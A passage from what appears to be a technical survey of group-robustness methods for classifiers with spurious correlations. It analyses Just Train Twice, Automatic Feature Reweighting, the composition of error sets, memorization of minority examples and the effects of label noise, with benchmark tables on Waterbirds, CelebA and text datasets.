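Of the four datasets, only CivilComments has a chosen $\lambda$ below AdaBoost's factor. However, Liu and colleagues tried no value above 6 on text, so a larger one might have done better. *Discovering Latent Groups for Robust Classification* (2026) tuned the method on two more image datasets, ISIC (skin lesions) and UMNIST (handwritten digits). It chose a single pass for the identification model on both, with a $\lambda$ of 50 on ISIC and 20 on UMNIST.

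### Tuning without group labels

Liu and colleagues repeated the tuning on Waterbirds and CelebA, but chose the settings with the highest average accuracy on the validation set. This table gives the resulting worst-group accuracy:

| Method | Waterbirds, tuned for average | Waterbirds, tuned for worst group | CelebA, tuned for average | CelebA, tuned for worst group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CVaR | 62.0% | 75.9% | 36.1% | 64.4% |
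| Learning from Failure | 44.1% | 78.0% | 24.4% | 77.2% |
| *Just Train Twice* | 62.5% | 86.7% | 40.6% | 81.1% |

Without group labels, *Just Train Twice* did about as well as no intervention. Sagawa and colleagues' fully trained networks had worst-group accuracies of 60.0% on Waterbirds and 41.1% on CelebA. Tuning for average accuracy typically led to longer training and a weaker penalty on large parameters, which both let a network fit its training data more completely.

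The validation set can be small. On Waterbirds, worst-group accuracy was still 86.9% with a tenth of the usual validation set (119 pictures), but it fell to 76.0% with a twentieth. On CelebA, it was still 82.2% with a twentieth (993 pictures). Labeling a hundred pictures takes little work, but somebody has to know that the background is the problem before they can label it.

Li and colleagues tried to avoid this by choosing the version of the network with the smallest difference in accuracy between classes, which requires only the ordinary labels. Classes must have similar accuracy if all groups do, but they could also have similar accuracy if the network did equally badly on waterbirds on land and landbirds on water. The rule still worked well for *Just Train Twice* on Waterbirds, where worst-group accuracy was 87.1%, and on CelebA it gave 75.4%.

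A similar rule failed in a later comparison. In *Rank-Constrained Adaptation for Reliable Real-World Performance*, Gourabathina, Jeong and colleagues (2026) tuned each method for accuracy on its worst class. *Just Train Twice* reached 71.2% on Waterbirds, against 69.1% for standard training, but did worse than standard training on CelebA, at 48.3% against 57.6%. The results most likely disagree because Li and colleagues kept many settings from the original paper, which Liu and colleagues had chosen with group labels. Li and colleagues' result shows that the stopping rule can work once most settings are good, but finding those settings without group labels is harder.

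### Automatic Feature Reweighting

The need to stop the identification model at the right time disappears if its mistakes come from data it has not trained on. Sung and Poggio's face detector collected false alarms from new images for the same reason. Qiu, Potapczynski and colleagues (2023), in *Simple and Fast Group Robustness by Automatic Feature Reweighting*, apply the idea to group robustness. Their method, AFR, has three steps:

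1. Set aside 20% of the training data, and train a network on the other 80% in the standard way until it fits them.
2. Run the network on the 20% and record the probability $\hat p_i$ that it gives to each example's correct label.
3. Retrain only the network's last layer on the 20%, with a penalty for moving far from its original parameters. Each example has the weight

$$\mu_i\;\propto\;\frac{1}{n_{y_i}}\,e^{-\gamma\hat p_i},$$

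where $n_{y_i}$ is the number of set-aside examples with the same label and $\gamma$ controls how strongly the weights favor mistakes.

Retraining the last layer can be enough because a network that relies on the background usually also learns features of the bird, and the last layer determines how much each feature affects the prediction. Retraining it also takes very little data. The set-aside part of Waterbirds contains only about eleven waterbirds on land. At $\gamma=4.4$, they receive 31% of the weight, and the other three groups receive between 15% and 31% each.

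AFR's weights are closer to AdaBoost's than the single factor in *Just Train Twice* is. AdaBoost weights an example by $e^{-yf(x)}$, where $f$ is the vote. The vote that minimizes the exponential loss is half the logarithm of the odds, so a probability $p$ for the correct label corresponds to a weight of $\sqrt{(1-p)/p}$. The table compares the two rules for examples with the same label, with both weights scaled to 1 at a probability of 50%:

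| Probability of the correct label | AdaBoost's weight | AFR's weight at $\gamma=4.4$ |
|---|---|---|
| 99% | 0.10 | 0.12 |
| 90% | 0.33 | 0.17 |
| 50% | 1 | 1 |
| 10% | 3.0 | 5.8 |
| 1% | 9.9 | 8.6 |
| 0.01% | 100 | 9.0 |

The rules differ most on examples that the model gets confidently wrong. AdaBoost's weight grows without limit as the probability of the correct label approaches zero, because its exponent contains the vote, which is unbounded. AFR's exponent contains that probability itself, which stays between 0 and 1, so no example can have more than $e^{\gamma}$ times the weight of another with the same label. At $\gamma=4.4$ that limit is 81. On MultiNLI, though, Qiu and colleagues searched values of $\gamma$ from 100 to 100,000, which makes the limit at least $e^{100}$, too large to matter in practice.

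Qiu and colleagues also tried two other weighting formulas on Waterbirds, focal loss's factor $(1-\hat p_i)^\gamma$ and $\hat p_i^{-\gamma}$. The second has no upper limit, and at $\gamma=\tfrac12$ it behaves much like AdaBoost's weight on badly misclassified examples. The worst-group accuracies were 89.3% and 89.1%, compared with 90.4% for AFR's own formula, and the differences are within the variation between runs. Limiting the weights therefore seems to matter little on clean data. The similarity to AdaBoost may be a coincidence, since they cite focal loss and *Just Train Twice* but nothing on boosting.

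AFR's worst-group accuracy was 82.0% on CelebA, 73.4% on MultiNLI and 68.7% on CivilComments. It exceeded the published results of *Just Train Twice* by 3.7 points on Waterbirds and by about one point on CelebA and MultiNLI, and its average accuracy was also higher on all three. It did not exceed the published worst-group accuracy on CivilComments. On chest X-rays from two sources, where a network can use marks left by the source to predict pneumonia, worst-group accuracy was 4.4% with standard training, 52.3% with *Just Train Twice* and 56.0% with AFR.

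AFR is also much faster. It added 6% to the time of standard training on average, while *Just Train Twice* took about three times as long as standard training. *Just Train Twice* takes longer than two ordinary runs because strong regularization slows the first run and the copied examples lengthen the second. On Waterbirds, the copies increase the training set from 4,795 pictures to about 30,000.

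Tuning still matters for AFR, though less. With 100 steps of retraining, no penalty and $\gamma$ fixed at 2, AFR reached 76.2% on Waterbirds and 81.1% on CelebA. With $\gamma=8$, it reached 84.1% and 61.0%. Both values beat standard training on both datasets, but $\gamma=8$ was better on Waterbirds and $\gamma=2$ was better on CelebA. Choosing between them requires some group labels, though five labeled pictures were nearly enough on Waterbirds.

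CelebA shows a limit of both methods. The network does worst on blond men and next worst on blond women. Because there are far more blond women, any rule that upweights mistakes gives them most of the extra weight. Qiu and colleagues trained a small network to find the weighting that would best balance the groups, using only the first model's predictions and the labels, but it could not balance them either. Retraining the last layer with weights based on the true groups reached 86%, so better information about the groups would help more than a better formula.

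### In the benchmark tables of 2026

Both methods are still standard baselines. AFR remains close to the best results on Waterbirds, but newer methods are well ahead of both on CelebA. The table gives worst-group accuracy. Its first two rows come from the comparison by Jo and colleagues, and the others are methods from 2026:

| Method | Use of validation group labels | Waterbirds | CelebA | CivilComments |
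|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Just Train Twice* | Tuning | 83.8% | 81.5% | 69.3% |
| AFR | Tuning | 90.4% | 82.0% | 68.7% |
| MARLA | Tuning | 90.7% | 85.0% | 72.9% |
| POTER | Setting the weights | 90.9% | 90.4% | 71.0% |
| ProME | Fitting the last layer | 93.1% | 89.3% | 78.7% |

MARLA, the method of Gourabathina and colleagues, builds directly on AFR. It uses the same exponential weights without the adjustment for class size, and restricts the correction to a few directions in which the network's mistakes concentrate. POTER, by Jo and colleagues, upweights training examples based on their similarity to a reference set, not their loss. The reference set is built from validation data with group labels. In *ProME*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) train several versions of a network and use the validation groups to fit a new last layer to each. POTER and ProME, the two methods with the best results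 on CelebA, thus use group labels for more than tuning, which is consistent with the limit Qiu and colleagues found.

Small differences in such tables mean little because many of the entries are copied from earlier papers. *Discovering Latent Groups for Robust Classification*, for example, takes its Waterbirds and CelebA figures for *Just Train Twice* from the 2021 paper. The 90.4% for AFR on Waterbirds is also the originally reported figure, but AFR reached 88.3% in a separate experiment by Jo and colleagues without added label noise.

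Results on medical records are less favorable. Gourabathina and colleagues tested *Just Train Twice* and AFR on GRACE, a registry of heart patients in which some combinations of age and sex are rare. Standard training had a worst-group accuracy of 93.3%. *Just Train Twice* reached 90.2% and AFR 87.6% when tuned with group labels, and 67.2% and 52.7% when tuned without them.

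## Which examples Just Train Twice upweights

*Just Train Twice* builds its error set without group labels. Liu and colleagues consulted the training set's group labels afterwards, to see where the selected examples came from. They looked first at the worst group, on which standard training has its lowest accuracy. In the table, recall is the share of that group that ends up in the error set, and precision is the share of the error set that comes from that group:

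| Dataset | Worst group | Share of training data | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | Waterbirds on land | 1.2% | 87.5% | 19.1% |
| CelebA | Blond men | 0.9% | 94.7% | 9.4% |
| MultiNLI | Neither entailed nor contradicted, with a negation | 1.0% | 67.1% | 2.2% |
| CivilComments | Toxic comments that mention Christians | 0.9% | 96.9% | 7.8% |

Precision is low on every dataset. On CelebA, the error set contains nearly every blond man, but also almost ten times as many other people. On MultiNLI, even the recall is less impressive than it looks, because the error set holds about 29% of the data, and a random sample of that size would contain about the same share of the worst group.

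### What else is in the error set

Liu and colleagues also report each group's enrichment, which is how many times more common the group is in the error set than in the training data. On Waterbirds it is 15.92 for waterbirds on land, 6.97 for landbirds on water, 2.40 for waterbirds on water and 0.02 for landbirds on land. Multiplying these figures by the group sizes gives the approximate contents of the error set:

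| Group | Training pictures | Pictures in the error set | Share of the group misclassified | Share of the error set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds on land (minority) | 56 | 49 | 88% | 19% |
| Landbirds on water (minority) | 184 | 69 | 37% | 27% |
| Waterbirds on water | 1,057 | 136 | 13% | 53% |
| Landbirds on land | 3,498 | 4 | 0.1% | 1% |

The two minority groups supply about 46% of the error set. Slightly more than half of the set consists of waterbirds on water, where the background points to the correct label, and waterbirds overall make up 72%. Liu and colleagues suspect that class imbalance is the reason. Only 23% of the training pictures show waterbirds, so when a network is uncertain, "landbird" is the better prediction.

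Class matters even more on CelebA. About three quarters of the error set are blond women, for whom the cue is correct, and almost none are women who are not blond, for whom it is wrong.

In CivilComments, the error set depends on whether a comment is toxic and hardly at all on the spurious attribute. Toxic comments are about 8.5 times as common in the error set as in the training data, whichever identity they mention, while non-toxic comments are at most 0.09 times as common. The identification model must have labeled nearly every comment non-toxic. Standard training classifies only 74.6% of the non-toxic comments about Black people correctly, presumably because it associates the mention with toxicity, yet these comments are almost absent from the error set. On this dataset, *Just Train Twice* is therefore roughly equivalent to upweighting toxic comments, which needs no identification model.

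MultiNLI's error set is the closest to a random sample. Its worst group has an enrichment of 2.2, and the smallest group, entailed pairs with a negation, has an enrichment of only 1.14. The identification model does clearly well on only one group, contradictions with a negation (enrichment 0.19), where the shortcut gives the right label.

### A theorem that predicts 72%

*Discovering Latent Groups for Robust Classification* proposes a classifier that sends misclassified examples down a separate branch, and supports it with a theorem about how many of those errors come from minority groups. Let $\rho$ be the share of examples whose spurious attribute matches the label. Suppose the network predicts the label that goes with the attribute, except in a fraction $\epsilon$ of cases. The minority groups' share of the errors is then

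$$\frac{(1-\epsilon)(1-\rho)}{\epsilon\rho+(1-\epsilon)(1-\rho)}.$$

The numerator counts the minority examples that the network gets wrong by following the attribute, and the other term in the denominator counts the majority examples it gets wrong by departing from it. For Waterbirds, *Discovering Latent Groups* uses $\rho=0.95$ and $\epsilon=0.02$, which gives a minority share of 72%, well above the 46% in the error set of *Just Train Twice*.

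The formula's assumption that $\epsilon$ is the same in every group is false. In the counts above, the identification model's prediction doesn't match the background for 0.1% of landbirds on land, about 13% of waterbirds on either background, and about 63% of landbirds on water. In nearly all of these cases, the model predicts "landbird" for a bird on water. The network uses the background but is also biased toward the more common label, and the formula doesn't account for that bias.

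Choosing a better value for $\epsilon$ doesn't fix the formula. The identification model departs from the background on about 5.5% of all pictures, and with that value the formula gives 48%, which is close. But it also predicts about 249 mistakes in the majority groups and 227 in the minority groups, when the real numbers are about 140 and 118. The ratio is right only by luck, because both predictions are nearly double the real numbers.

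The paper's conclusion warns about class imbalance, because a small error rate in a large, easy group can produce more mistakes than there are examples in the minority group. On Waterbirds, for example, 13% of the waterbirds on water is more than twice the number of waterbirds on land.

### Removing and swapping examples

When Liu and colleagues removed waterbirds on water from the error set, worst-group accuracy fell from 86.7% to 80.7%. Some of that drop may have come from the upweight factor. If the factor stayed at 100, landbirds would have made up 87% of the weight among images with water backgrounds, and water would have become a cue for landbirds.

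Another experiment points more clearly to class balance. Liu and colleagues used the true group labels to upweight every minority example and nothing else, which is what an error set with perfect precision and recall would do. The results were much worse than those of *Just Train Twice*:

| Upweighted examples | Waterbirds, worst group | Waterbirds, average | CelebA, worst group | CelebA, average |
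|---|---|---|---|---|
| All minority examples | 75.9% | 96.7% | 57.2% | 93.4% |
| The error set | 86.7% | 93.3% | 81.1% | 88.0% |

On Waterbirds, this kind of upweighting can make the background uninformative, but it can't make waterbirds less rare. They are 23% of both the minority and the majority examples, so they hold 23% of the total weight whatever factor the minority examples get. Upweighting the error set by a factor of 100 raises their share to 64%. On CelebA, 98% of the minority examples are women who are not blond, so blond men get very little of the extra weight and blond hair becomes even rarer. Group labels are more useful when each group can have its own weight. Sagawa and colleagues reached 88.0% on Waterbirds by sampling all four groups equally.

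Which members of a group are in the error set seems to matter much less. Liu and colleagues replaced every picture in the Waterbirds error set with a random picture from the same group, and worst-group accuracy fell by only 0.7 points, to 86.0%. It should have fallen much more if the method worked by finding especially instructive pictures. The test provides little evidence about waterbirds on land, because the error set already contains 49 of the 56 training pictures in that group, so most of the replacements would have been pictures already in the set. It is more informative about the error set's other two large components, because the set includes only 37% of the landbirds on water and 13% of the waterbirds on water.

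Liu and colleagues also tried a looser swap, which preserved only the division between minority and majority examples, and it lowered worst-group accuracy more. Replacing the minority pictures with random minority pictures lowered worst-group accuracy slightly, but replacing the majority pictures with random majority pictures lowered it a lot. The error set has about 140 majority pictures, 136 of them waterbirds. A random 140 would include only about 32 waterbirds, and the rest would be landbirds on land, which don't need upweighting. The two swap tests are therefore consistent if worst-group accuracy depends on the proportions of all four groups.

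### Recomputing the error set

To see whether *Just Train Twice* would benefit from repeated reweighting, as in AdaBoost, Liu and colleagues trained an identification model on Waterbirds for 50 passes, and then replaced the error set at regular intervals with the final model's own current mistakes. They tuned the other settings again for each interval:

| Passes between updates | Worst-group accuracy | Average accuracy |
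|---|---|---|
| 10 | 77.1% | 89.2% |
| 20 | 72.1% | 86.3% |
| 30 | 86.8% | 91.4% |
| 50 | 88.6% | 93.1% |

Just Train Twice concludes that keeping the error set fixed appears to be critical. The table supports only the weaker claim that frequent updates hurt, since updating every 50 passes did at least as well as never updating (86.7%).

The likely reason is that the method keeps only the final model. Once that model correctly classifies a picture of a waterbird on land, the picture leaves the error set and loses all its extra weight at the next update. The model can then go back to relying on the background and get the picture wrong again. AdaBoost avoids this by keeping every learner's vote and letting its weights build up. So the experiment shows only that boosting's reweighting works poorly without the vote.

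CVaR training changes its selection of high-loss examples even more often, at every step. Liu and colleagues tracked that selection during training, using the value of $\alpha$ that had worked best on each dataset. On Waterbirds $\alpha$ was 0.2, so the selection contained 959 pictures. It alternated between waterbirds on land and the other groups, and sometimes included as few as 20% of the waterbirds on land. Even if it had included all 56, they would have made up less than 6% of the selection, compared with 19% of the error set in *Just Train Twice*.

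The selection on CelebA failed in another way, because it was so small that most blond men got no weight. With $\alpha=0.00852$, it contained as many photographs as there are blond men, but only 13% of the blond men were selected. Precision was also 13%, slightly better than the 9.4% of *Just Train Twice*. On MultiNLI, with $\alpha=0.5$, the worst group's share of the selection steadily declined during training.

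CVaR training does not target any particular group, so it may stop selecting waterbirds on land. A fixed error set gives training a stable target, and the validation groups can help choose a good set.

### Hard examples within a group

Research on coresets, small subsets chosen for training in place of the full dataset, has tested the effect of individual difficulty more directly. In *The Impact of Coreset Selection on Spurious Correlations and Group Robustness*, Dharmasiri, Yang and colleagues (2025) scored examples by how far a trained network's predicted probabilities were from the correct label. They then built subsets, fixing the number of examples from each group and varying only which ones they chose. On Waterbirds and UrbanCars (where a nearby object is a misleading cue for the type of car), choosing each group's hardest examples gave worst-group accuracy similar to or lower than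 choosing examples at random from each group.

If the group labels are unknown, choosing hard examples changes the group proportions too. The next table gives Dharmasiri and colleagues' worst-group accuracy after training on only 10% of the data. MetaShift is a set of cat and dog photographs in which the cats are usually indoors and the dogs outdoors. All the subsets were balanced by class as far as the data allowed:

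| Dataset | Random 10% | Hardest 10% | Groups balanced as far as possible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 40.5% | 68.5% | 88.6% |
| MetaShift | 58.5% | 11.4% | 81.7% |
| CelebA | 75.6% | 41.7% | 76.1% |
| MultiNLI | 58.4% | 7.7% | 63.2% |
| CivilComments | 77.9% | 5.0% | 72.2% |

Waterbirds, the field's standard example, is the exception here. After training on the hardest tenth of examples, average accuracy was 19.5% on MultiNLI and 10.0% on CivilComments, worse than guessing. These models had probably learned to reverse the easy pattern, as the language models did when He and colleagues dropped the examples that a biased model got right. *Just Train Twice* keeps the easy examples at their normal weight, which protects it from the most severe reversal.

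Results with the same score can also vary widely with the training setup. In *Mitigating Spurious Correlations with Memorization-Guided Dataset De-Biasing*, Fazla and Hashemi (2026) got 88.1% on Waterbirds from the hardest tenth, almost 20 points more than Dharmasiri and colleagues. On MetaShift, Fazla and Hashemi got 35.2% from the hardest tenth, compared with 66.0% for a random tenth.

Fazla and Hashemi argue that such scores mostly measure whether the spurious attribute matches the label, and say little about how hard the bird itself is to recognize. Let $\beta^s$ and $\beta^c$ be the strengths of the spurious feature and the real one, and let $\alpha$ now stand for the share of majority examples. They prove, for a simplified model of a very wide network, that if

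$$\beta^s(2\alpha-1)>\beta^c,$$

there is an early period of training in which every majority example has an expected loss below $\ln 2$ and every minority example has one above it. A loss of $\ln 2$ corresponds to a probability of 50% for the correct label, so the network gets the majority right and the minority wrong, regardless of how clear each bird is. This explains why a high loss is informative about groups. It does not explain the 136 waterbirds on water in the error set, which the theorem would place on the correct side.

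To fix this, they score the two features separately. They first train a biased network, then train a second network on what the first leaves unexplained, much as DRiFt does. The first network's losses indicate which examples lack the shortcut, and the second's indicate how hard the real feature is. Ordinary class-balanced training on the 10% of the data chosen this way reached 91.9% on Waterbirds and 79.4% on MetaShift.

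*Just Train Twice* cannot find one kind of hard example that may matter individually, the kind with an easy misleading cue and a hard real feature. Mulchandani and Kim (2025), who prune data instead of upweighting it, show in *Severing Spurious Correlations with Data Pruning* that a small number of these examples can be enough to make a network rely on the cue. For example, if a photo shows a blurred duck on a lake, the network can predict its label from the water, so the photo's loss is low and it never enters the error set.

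### Memorized minority examples

A network can also stop making mistakes on a minority group's training examples without learning to recognize the group's members. In *Uncovering Memorization Effect in the Presence of Spurious Correlations*, You, Dai and colleagues (2025) trained a network on Waterbirds in the standard way, then switched off up to three neurons, choosing those to which a group's loss was most sensitive. Training accuracy changed by up to 12 points in the minority groups but by only about 2 in the majority groups. Accuracy on new minority pictures stayed fairly stable, which suggests that the neurons had stored particular training pictures. If minority pictures were more sensitive only because they lay closer to the decision boundary, where any disturbance can change the prediction, accuracy on new ones should have changed too.

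Nanfack and Belilovsky (2025), in *FairDropout*, found a similar pattern on CelebA. They removed neurons one at a time until the network changed its prediction for a photograph, and photographs of blond men required fewer removals than those of other people. Removing the neurons tied to a single blond man improved worst-group accuracy on new photographs in about 75% of cases. They then trained a network in which each example has some neurons assigned to it, and dropped all of those neurons when making predictions. Without upweighting, this raised worst-group accuracy from about 45% to about 80%, close to what *Just Train Twice* achieves.

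An identification model has to stop training before it memorizes the examples it misclassifies. Memorization may also contribute to the trouble with updating the error set frequently, because the final model can memorize an upweighted image, which then drops out of the next error set.

Kumar (2026), in *Perturbation Sensitivity at Convergence*, tries to use memorization to find minority examples without early stopping, based on the idea that memorized predictions are fragile. Kumar trains a network on Waterbirds until it converges, blurs every training image, and flags those whose predicted label changes. This flagged about 70% of each minority group, compared with 7.3% of landbirds on land and 3.5% of waterbirds on water.

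Of the 462 flagged pictures, 169 came from the minority groups. That is a precision of 37%, lower than the 46% for the error set of *Just Train Twice*, but a recall of 70% against 49%. The false alarms are also different, since most of them are landbirds on land. Kumar then divided each class into flagged and unflagged pictures and sampled the four resulting sets equally:

| Training | Worst-group accuracy | Overall accuracy |
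|---|---|---|
| Standard | 57.3% | 85.8% |
| Balanced with flagged pictures | 80.8% | 88.9% |
| Balanced with true groups | 85.8% | 92.3% |

The method flagged almost twice as many pictures as the minority groups contain, yet it recovered most of the improvement that true group labels give. Kumar reasons that giving a majority picture too much weight does little harm, whereas a minority picture that the method misses gets too little weight. This is consistent with the low precision of the error sets in *Just Train Twice*, though Kumar's evidence comes from one dataset and a single training run.

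It is also unclear how much the flags contributed. Sampling the four sets equally gives waterbirds and landbirds equal weight, unlike standard training, and Kumar did not test class balancing alone. Fazla and Hashemi did, and got 81.2% worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds without identifying any minority examples. Their training settings differed, so the results are not directly comparable, but class balance could account for much of the gain from 57.3% to 80.8%.

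## Label noise in group-robustness training

The error sets of *Just Train Twice* contain many majority-group examples, and upweighting these does little harm as long as their labels are right. Upweighting mislabeled examples is riskier. Mislabeled examples, as You and colleagues point out, are atypical, like minority-group examples. A network that has not yet memorized them usually gets both kinds wrong, so both enter the error set.

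### Flipped labels in Waterbirds and CelebA

Oh, Lee and colleagues (2022), in *Improving Group Robustness Under Noisy Labels Using Predictive Uncertainty*, measured the damage by flipping 10%, 20% or 30% of the labels at random. The table gives worst-group accuracy, with average accuracy in brackets:

| Dataset and method | No flips | 10% | 20% | 30% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds, standard training | 68.7% (96.9%) | 64.8% (94.5%) | 64.9% (91.3%) | 62.9% (89.3%) |
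| Waterbirds, Learning from Failure | 71.0% (94.7%) | 71.0% (91.4%) | 72.6% (85.8%) | 66.0% (89.9%) |
| Waterbirds, *Just Train Twice* | 84.6% (86.5%) | 56.5% (67.0%) | 6.0% (13.5%) | 2.7% (10.7%) |
| CelebA, standard training | 48.7% (95.2%) | 47.7% (92.7%) | 48.0% (89.1%) | 48.5% (85.8%) |
| CelebA, Learning from Failure | 78.8% (87.1%) | 8.0% (21.7%) | 2.7% (8.9%) | 5.2% (23.6%) |
| CelebA, *Just Train Twice* | 82.2% (91.5%) | 74.8% (81.0%) | 24.5% (35.7%) | 15.1% (25.8%) |

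On Waterbirds, Just Train Twice was 16 points better than standard training without label noise but 8 points worse at 10% noise. At 20%, its average accuracy was far below the 50% expected from random guessing, so the network must have learned to predict the wrong label for most pictures. It degraded less on CelebA at 10% noise. At 20%, its worst-group accuracy on CelebA had a standard deviation of 36 points, so some networks probably collapsed while others did not. Learning from Failure collapsed on CelebA at 10% noise. It was stable on Waterbirds, where it had barely improved on standard training even without noise.

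Tuning the upweight factor at each noise level might avoid the worst of this. Oh and colleagues list a single factor of about 50 for both datasets, so they apparently did not retune it. A factor of 1 turns the second stage into standard training, and anyone with clean validation labels would notice that smaller factors work better.

Real measurement errors may cause similar trouble. Oh and colleagues also trained networks to predict how strongly a drug binds to a protein, using Davis, a dataset of 30,056 laboratory measurements on 68 drugs and 442 proteins. The measurements are noisy because laboratory conditions vary, and a network can take a shortcut by using only the drug or only the protein. The groups are the individual drugs and proteins. *Just Train Twice* needs misclassified examples, which do not exist when the target is a number, so a variant instead upweighted the 500 training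 examples with the highest loss. With this variant, the mean squared error in the worst group was 1.196, compared with 0.860 under standard training. Noise is a plausible but unproven cause, because the amount of noise in these data is unknown and there is no clean version to compare with.

### Why the predictions reverse

An illustration with made-up numbers shows how upweighting can push accuracy below chance. Take 10,000 examples with two labels, 5% of them in minority groups, and flip 10% of the labels in every group. Suppose the identification model follows the shortcut exactly. It then misclassifies every example whose recorded label disagrees with the shortcut:

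| Examples | Number | In the error set | Total weight at $\lambda=50$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority, correct label | 8,550 | No | 8,550 |
| Majority, wrong label | 950 | Yes | 47,500 |
| Minority, correct label | 450 | Yes | 22,500 |
| Minority, wrong label | 50 | No | 50 |

About 68% of the error set is mislabeled. The 50 mislabeled minority examples are not in the error set because their wrong labels agree with the shortcut. For instance, a landbird on water that is labeled "waterbird" has a label that matches its background.

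In the majority groups, wrong labels now hold 85% of the weight. If $\eta$ is the share of flipped labels, they outweigh the right ones whenever

$$\lambda>\frac{1-\eta}{\eta}.$$

That limit is 9 at 10% noise, 4 at 20% and about 2.3 at 30%. In the minority groups, the right labels have almost all the weight. A final model that always predicts the opposite of the shortcut therefore matches 89% of the total weight, though its accuracy on the true labels is 5%. A model that recognizes every bird matches only 40% of the weight. Without flipped labels, that model would match all of the weight at any $\lambda$, so Liu and colleagues could use a factor of 100 on Waterbirds. By this arithmetic, a factor of 100 tolerates wrong labels in only 1% of the majority.

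The illustration fits the average accuracies of 13.5% and 10.7% on Waterbirds reasonably well. It also fits a simulation by Oh and colleagues with 1,000 majority and five minority examples, about a fifth of them randomly labeled. There, *Just Train Twice* learned a boundary that fit the minority examples but not the majority.

The arithmetic overstates the harm at 10% noise. With a factor of 50, far above 9, average accuracy was still 67% on Waterbirds and 81% on CelebA. Real identification models do not follow the shortcut exactly, and they may already have fitted some of the flipped labels, which keeps those examples out of the error set. Oh and colleagues also kept the version of each network with the best worst-group validation accuracy, and that version may come from early in training, before the wrong labels have had their full effect.

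### Comparison with boosting

Limiting the weights, as LogitBoost does, makes boosting less sensitive to noise. *Just Train Twice* also limits the weights, and it reweights only once, but neither feature protects it from noise, because upweighting by a factor of 50 is enough to reverse the majority groups in one step. If every learner has an error of 30%, AdaBoost has to misclassify an example five times in a row before that example has 50 times the weight of one that every learner gets right.

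AdaBoost's own factor would have been safer in the illustration. The identification model has an error rate of 14% on the recorded labels, so the factor would be $0.86/0.14$, or about 6.1, which is below the limit of 9. The same holds at any noise rate below 50%. If the minority groups make up a share $m$ of the data, the error rate of a model that follows the shortcut is

$$\varepsilon=\eta+m(1-2\eta).$$

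This is larger than $\eta$, so AdaBoost's factor $(1-\varepsilon)/\varepsilon$ is smaller than $(1-\eta)/\eta$. Noise adds errors, which lowers AdaBoost's factor but leaves a factor tuned on clean data unchanged. AdaBoost has problems later, as its weights compound over many rounds. AdaBoost also keeps the first model's vote, whereas *Just Train Twice* discards the first model, which in the illustration predicts about 95% of the true labels correctly.

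Long and Servedio's theorem does not explain the collapse. The theorem, which *The perils of being unhinged* (2021) restates, concerns a model that only chooses one weight for each feature in a fixed list. A deep network also learns the features, and its loss is not a convex function of its parameters. Mansour and colleagues quote a later paper that calls all methods based on convex losses "inherently ill-suited to random label noise". That would include most neural networks, but the theorem does not cover them.

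The theorem's setting is much closer to methods that retrain only a network's last layer, such as Automatic Feature Reweighting (AFR), because these methods keep the features fixed. However, real features may not have the shape that causes the failure.

### Noise when the groups are known

Label noise can also harm methods that don't select examples by their errors. Group DRO uses the training set's group labels instead. In tests by Jo and colleagues, its worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds fell from 90.6% to 72.9%, 54.3% and 52.2% as the noise rose to 10%, 20% and 30%. On CelebA it fell from 89.3% to 54.8%.

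Part of the reason may be that a group combines a label with a background. If the groups are based on the recorded labels, at 30% noise the group of waterbirds on land contains about 1,049 mislabeled landbirds and 39 correctly labeled waterbirds. Group DRO then upweights this group because its loss is high. If the groups are based on the true labels instead, about 17 of the 56 waterbirds on land are mislabeled, and heavily weighting so few images makes the network more likely to memorize them.

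Other evidence suggests that knowing the groups can help more than this. Oh and colleagues tested Spread Spurious Attribute, which infers the training groups from a small labeled set and then runs group DRO. It still had a worst-group accuracy of 74.7% on Waterbirds at 30% noise. Stromberg, Ayyagari and colleagues (2024), in *Label Noise Robustness for Domain-Agnostic Fair Corrections via Nearest Neighbors Label Spreading*, found an even smaller drop when noise affected only the last layer. They took networks trained on clean labels, flipped labels in half of the validation set, and retrained the last layer on that half. The table gives worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds:

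| Last-layer method | No flips | 10% | 20% | 30% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal weight for every group | 91.6% | 90.9% | 88.3% | 84.8% |
| RAD | 91.2% | 79.3% | 50.7% | 19.5% |
| SELF | 92.8% | 7.6% | 1.4% | 0.7% |

Equal group weights lost only seven points, even though the theorem covers linear models trained on fixed features with a convex loss, like this one. The retraining data made the task easier because the background does not predict the label in Waterbirds' validation set.

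RAD (regularized annotation of domains) essentially applies *Just Train Twice* to the last layer, upweighting the mistakes of a heavily penalized identification model. SELF retrains on only the highest-loss mistakes, with equal numbers from each class. Because it leaves out everything the first model gets right, it in effect uses an infinite $\lambda$, which explains why it collapsed at 10% noise. These results come from a different setup, so they help confirm the pattern that Oh and colleagues found.

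Mislabeled examples enter the error set even when the identification model is resistant to label noise. Stromberg and colleagues explain that such a model predicts a mislabeled example's true label, which differs from the given label, so the example counts as an error. The more accurately the model predicts true labels, the larger the share of its errors that are mislabeled examples.

AFR declined less steeply than these methods. In tests by Jo and colleagues, it fell from 88.3% to 52.9% on Waterbirds at 30% noise, and only from 66.2% to 63.3% on CivilComments. They suggest that on CivilComments, tuning on the validation data selected nearly uniform weights once labels were noisy, and that most of AFR's remaining benefit came from balancing toxic and non-toxic comments. Retuning can thus limit the harm, but it removes most of the emphasis on mistakes.

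### Selecting uncertain examples

Minority examples and mislabeled examples can have the same loss, so loss alone cannot distinguish them. DORO and the small-loss rule, which discard high-loss examples, may therefore discard minority examples too. A remedy needs another signal that picks out minority examples without picking out mislabeled ones.

Oh and colleagues use uncertainty instead. If a model gives label $k$ a probability of $p_k$, the entropy of its prediction is

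$$-\sum_k p_k\log p_k,$$

which is highest when all labels are equally likely. The formula does not contain the recorded label, so flipping that label leaves the entropy unchanged unless the model has learned from the flip. Their method, END (entropy-based debiasing), works like this:

1. Train an identification model with a loss of $2-2p_y$, where $p_y$ is the probability of the recorded label. This loss never exceeds 2, so a mislabeled example cannot dominate training. Add a penalty for overconfident predictions.
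2. Save several versions of the model during training, with random noise added to the updates, and average their predictions.
3. Select the training examples with the highest entropy.
4. Add many copies of them to the data (100 on Waterbirds, 50 on CelebA), and train a second model in the standard way.

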